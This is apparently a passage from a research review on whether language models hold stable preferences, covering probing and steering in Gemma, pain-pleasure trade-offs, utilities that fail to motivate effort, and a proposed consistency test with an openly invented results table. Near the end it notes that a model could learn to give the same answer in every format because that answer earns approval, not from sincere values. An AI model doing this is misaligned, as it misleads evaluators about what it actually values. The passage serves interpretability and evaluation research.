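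A model with several rankings may not have several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B also needed 4.9 rankings when asked which of two cities has more people, a question on which a model can be confused but can hardly have competing values. Gemma's single ranking is easier to interpret, and it suggests that a model can have one stable order of moral priorities, at least for this task. For other models, an average can mislead, because a model that recommends reporting the nurse's colleague 60% of the time may have one weak preference or two firm and opposite ones. If it has two, a user who asks once sees only one of them.

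### A direction inside the model that controls its choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences in a model's internal states. They showed Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time, in random order, and had it choose one to complete. The tasks included maths problems, stories and harmful requests. They used these choices to calculate a number for each task, called its utility. The larger the gap between two tasks' utilities, the more likely the model is to choose the task with the higher one.

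They then showed the model each task alone and trained a linear probe on its state at the marker that ends the user's turn. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated at 0.867 with the fitted utilities. When they left a whole topic out of training, the correlation for that topic's tasks was still about 0.834. A probe on a separate text-embedding model, which mainly captures what a task is about, did worse.

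The probe's output also changed when the model's preferences changed but the task stayed the same. Gilg and colleagues had the model adopt a character from a ten-sentence biography, and edited one sentence so that the character found a topic either fascinating or dull. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe ranked the task on that topic first among 50. When the model adopted an evil persona and was given prewritten replies to harmful and harmless requests, the probe scored the harmful ones higher, the reverse of its usual order.

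To test whether this direction affects choices, they added it to the residual stream over one task's words and subtracted it over the other's. At layer 23 of 62, moving from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one raised how often the model chose the steered task from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering worked mainly in layers 17 to 26.

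The intervention acts on the words of the tasks, well before the model names one, and Gilg and colleagues ran every pair in both orders. A late bonus for a letter or position could not produce this result. Gemma's choice must depend on something it represents about each task, which is good evidence that it evaluates content at moderate depth. This supports a limited kind of trust, that the model's choices between tasks depend on what the tasks are.

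The direction might still make a task more prominent instead of more attractive, and Gilg and colleagues do not completely rule this out. In the persuasion study by Sun and colleagues, one attention head copied whichever option a feature made it attend to. The persona results count against prominence as the whole explanation. So does the finding that the same direction changed the model's stated willingness to do a task when the request contained only one.

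Gemma can also choose without this direction. Removing it left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, so other parts of the state must carry enough information. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe was even more accurate, with a correlation of 0.943, but a pilot with ten pairs found almost no steering effect. The evidence that choices can be controlled this way therefore comes from one model.

Gilg and colleagues also traced the choice to the end of the prompt. They took the state at the end-of-turn marker from a second prompt, which had the same two tasks in the opposite order, and copied it into the original run. Copying it at a single layer from 28 to 34 reversed more than half of the choices, but copying it at layer 35 or at any layer up to 24 reversed almost none. In a smaller test that copied the state at all layers, 84% of choices reversed. The rate was 75% when the second prompt called the tasks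 1 and 2 instead of A and B, but fell to 31% when that prompt contained two unrelated tasks. They conclude that the state stores both a place in the list and the identity of the preferred task.

The labels evidently matter little at this point, but the evidence that the model stores the identity of the chosen task is doubtful. Suppose the model prefers a story to a maths problem in both orders. If the copied state encoded "the story", the model would still choose the story. If it encoded "the second task", the model would switch to the maths problem. Reversals therefore point to a stored position when the preference is the same in both orders. Mueller and colleagues also found a stored position for factual questions. Reversals may be less common with unrelated tasks only because the stored position competes with the model's evaluation of the new tasks.

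### What averaging over order leaves out

Randomizing the order of the tasks keeps a preference for the first position from favouring any particular task on average, but leaves the preference itself unexamined. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting models that judge other models' replies, estimates this preference separately, as a bonus for the reply that comes first. As with Buchanan and Foster's estimates, the size of the bonus doesn't show whether the model adds it after comparing the replies or evaluates a reply more favourably because it comes first.

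Gilg and colleagues' probe could help separate these explanations, but their training data can't, because it consists of tasks shown alone and utilities that average over order. A researcher could take pairs of tasks where the model's choice reverses when their order does, and compare the probe's scores over each task's words in both orders. If a task scores higher when it comes first, order has affected the evaluation. If the scores stay the same while the choice changes, the bias probably arises later, although the probe could miss an effect that lies in another direction.

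### Choices about pain and pleasure

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) traced a simpler preference in Gemma-2-9B. The model had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and maximise its points, which equalled the number chosen. In some prompts, choosing 3 would also bring a feeling of pain, and in others, choosing 2 would bring pleasure.

From the first two layers onward, a probe at the last token perfectly separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts. This is weak evidence of anything like an evaluation, because the prompts contain different words, and a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.74. The researchers also scored the probes on the same prompts they had used for training.

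Changing the choice was much harder. Without intervention, the digit 2 led 3 by 1.25 logits. Adding a vector that pointed from pain to pleasure had the largest effect at the attention output of layer 14, where it raised the lead by 2.0 logits or lowered it by 2.2, depending on the vector's sign. At low strength the vector had hardly any effect, and in the residual stream at layer 13 its effect was reversed. A vector aimed directly at the two digits moved the lead by 50 logits or more at the same strength. Bianco and Shiller examined only the first 16 of 42 layers, so a later layer could matter more.

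The design also makes the steering result hard to interpret. Pain attached to 3 and pleasure attached to 2 are both reasons to choose 2, so replacing pain with pleasure needn't change the choice. Because the experiment never swapped the digits' roles, the vector may carry information about digits as well as feelings.

A preliminary test shows how much the form of a description can matter. When the prompt rated the pleasure from 1 to 10, the model gave up a point for it in 98% of valid answers, and even at the lowest rating it did so in at least 36 of 50 samples. When the prompt described the pleasure in words, from "extremely mild" to "exhilarating", the model gave up the point in only one of 400 samples. A model with a stable preference for pleasure would not give up a point more readily for a pleasure rated 1 out of 10 than for an exhilarating one. Perhaps a number is easier to weigh against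 points, in which case the format changed what the model compared.

### Preferences that did not work as incentives

Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes such as policies and saving the lives of people in different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

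They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged pairs of texts without seeing the promised outcome.

| Difference between the two prompts | Preferred text | Share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% |
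| With or without an appeal for effort | With appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | Harmful | 40.5% |

The result for ranked outcomes did not differ reliably from 50%, either overall or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The appeal for effort worked in 25 of the 28, so the models could write better and the judges could notice. The promised outcomes did have some effect, since harmful ones led to worse texts, but safety training alone might explain that. The utilities seem to describe how these models answer questions about outcomes, but give little reason to expect the models to work harder for the outcomes they rank highly.

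Preferences may show in other kinds of behaviour. *Value Leakage* reports an experiment in which models had to send money with a tool that always failed. All of them tried more often for some recipients than for others, and the number of attempts correlated with how much they said they liked a donation to each one. This number may be a more sensitive measure of preference than essay quality, but a correlation can't show that the liking caused the models to keep trying.

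Other studies found that models' answers match their choices imperfectly. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) measured models' values from token probabilities, from the probability of whole answers and from generated text. All three measures changed considerably with the format and correlated only weakly with the actions the models preferred. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict their choices in the last round of games, where they no longer had to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would take for themselves.

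### A test for one stated value

Suppose a model says that the nurse should report the error. A researcher can first ask for the choice in balanced forms, as Huang did, and repeat each form several times. Some versions should also allow "no preference", to test whether the model still picks a side. The researcher then keeps each option list unchanged but asks the model to rate both actions from 0 to 10, naming them in words. As in the proposed formatting experiment, these ratings should change only if the model's evaluation of the actions changes.

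The table gives invented results for three dilemmas in which the researcher swaps the letters. The lead is in logits, and the rating gap is the rating of reporting minus the rating of talking.

| Dilemma | Lead, original letters | Lead, swapped letters | Rating gap, original | Rating gap, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague hid a serious error | 3.1 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Colleague made a harmless error | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
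| Colleague made repeated small errors | 2.4 | −1.8 | 3.1 | −2.2 |

For the serious error, the letters shift the lead by 1.2 logits but never reverse it, and the ratings hardly change. A reader may infer that the model has a stable stance on this dilemma and expect it to recommend reporting the error when the question appears in a new format too. If the model still chooses "no preference" when that option is available, a description of its stance should say so, because the model then favors one answer but doesn't give it unless it has to choose.

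The letters have the same 1.2-logit effect in the case of the harmless error, but here that is enough to reverse the choice. The ratings are nearly equal in both versions. The model therefore has little or no preference between the actions, and the format determined its choice. It would be wrong to conclude that the model favours reporting or that its moral views depend on letters.

With repeated small errors, the ratings reverse when the choice does. The letters therefore affect more than which answer the model selects, and the average rating gap of 0.45 describes neither version. A reader can attribute a view to the model only under the format that produced it. Because a rating is also an answer, the researcher should confirm the change with replies in the model's own words or, in an open-weight model, by patching the states over the two actions.

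A model can pass this test without sincerely holding the value it states. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* gives the extreme example of a scoring method that always assigns equal probability to every option, which is perfectly robust but meaningless. Developers can also train for consistency directly, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes training that rewards a model for giving the same verdict regardless of order. A model could learn to recommend reporting in every format because that answer earns approval.

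Predicting what the model will do requires a separate test in which it acts. The researcher could let it manage a hospital's records, with one tool that files an incident report and another that messages the colleague, and show it the serious error without asking for its opinion. A hospital that plans to use the model this way would learn more from seeing which tool it uses across many such cases than from another round of balanced questions.
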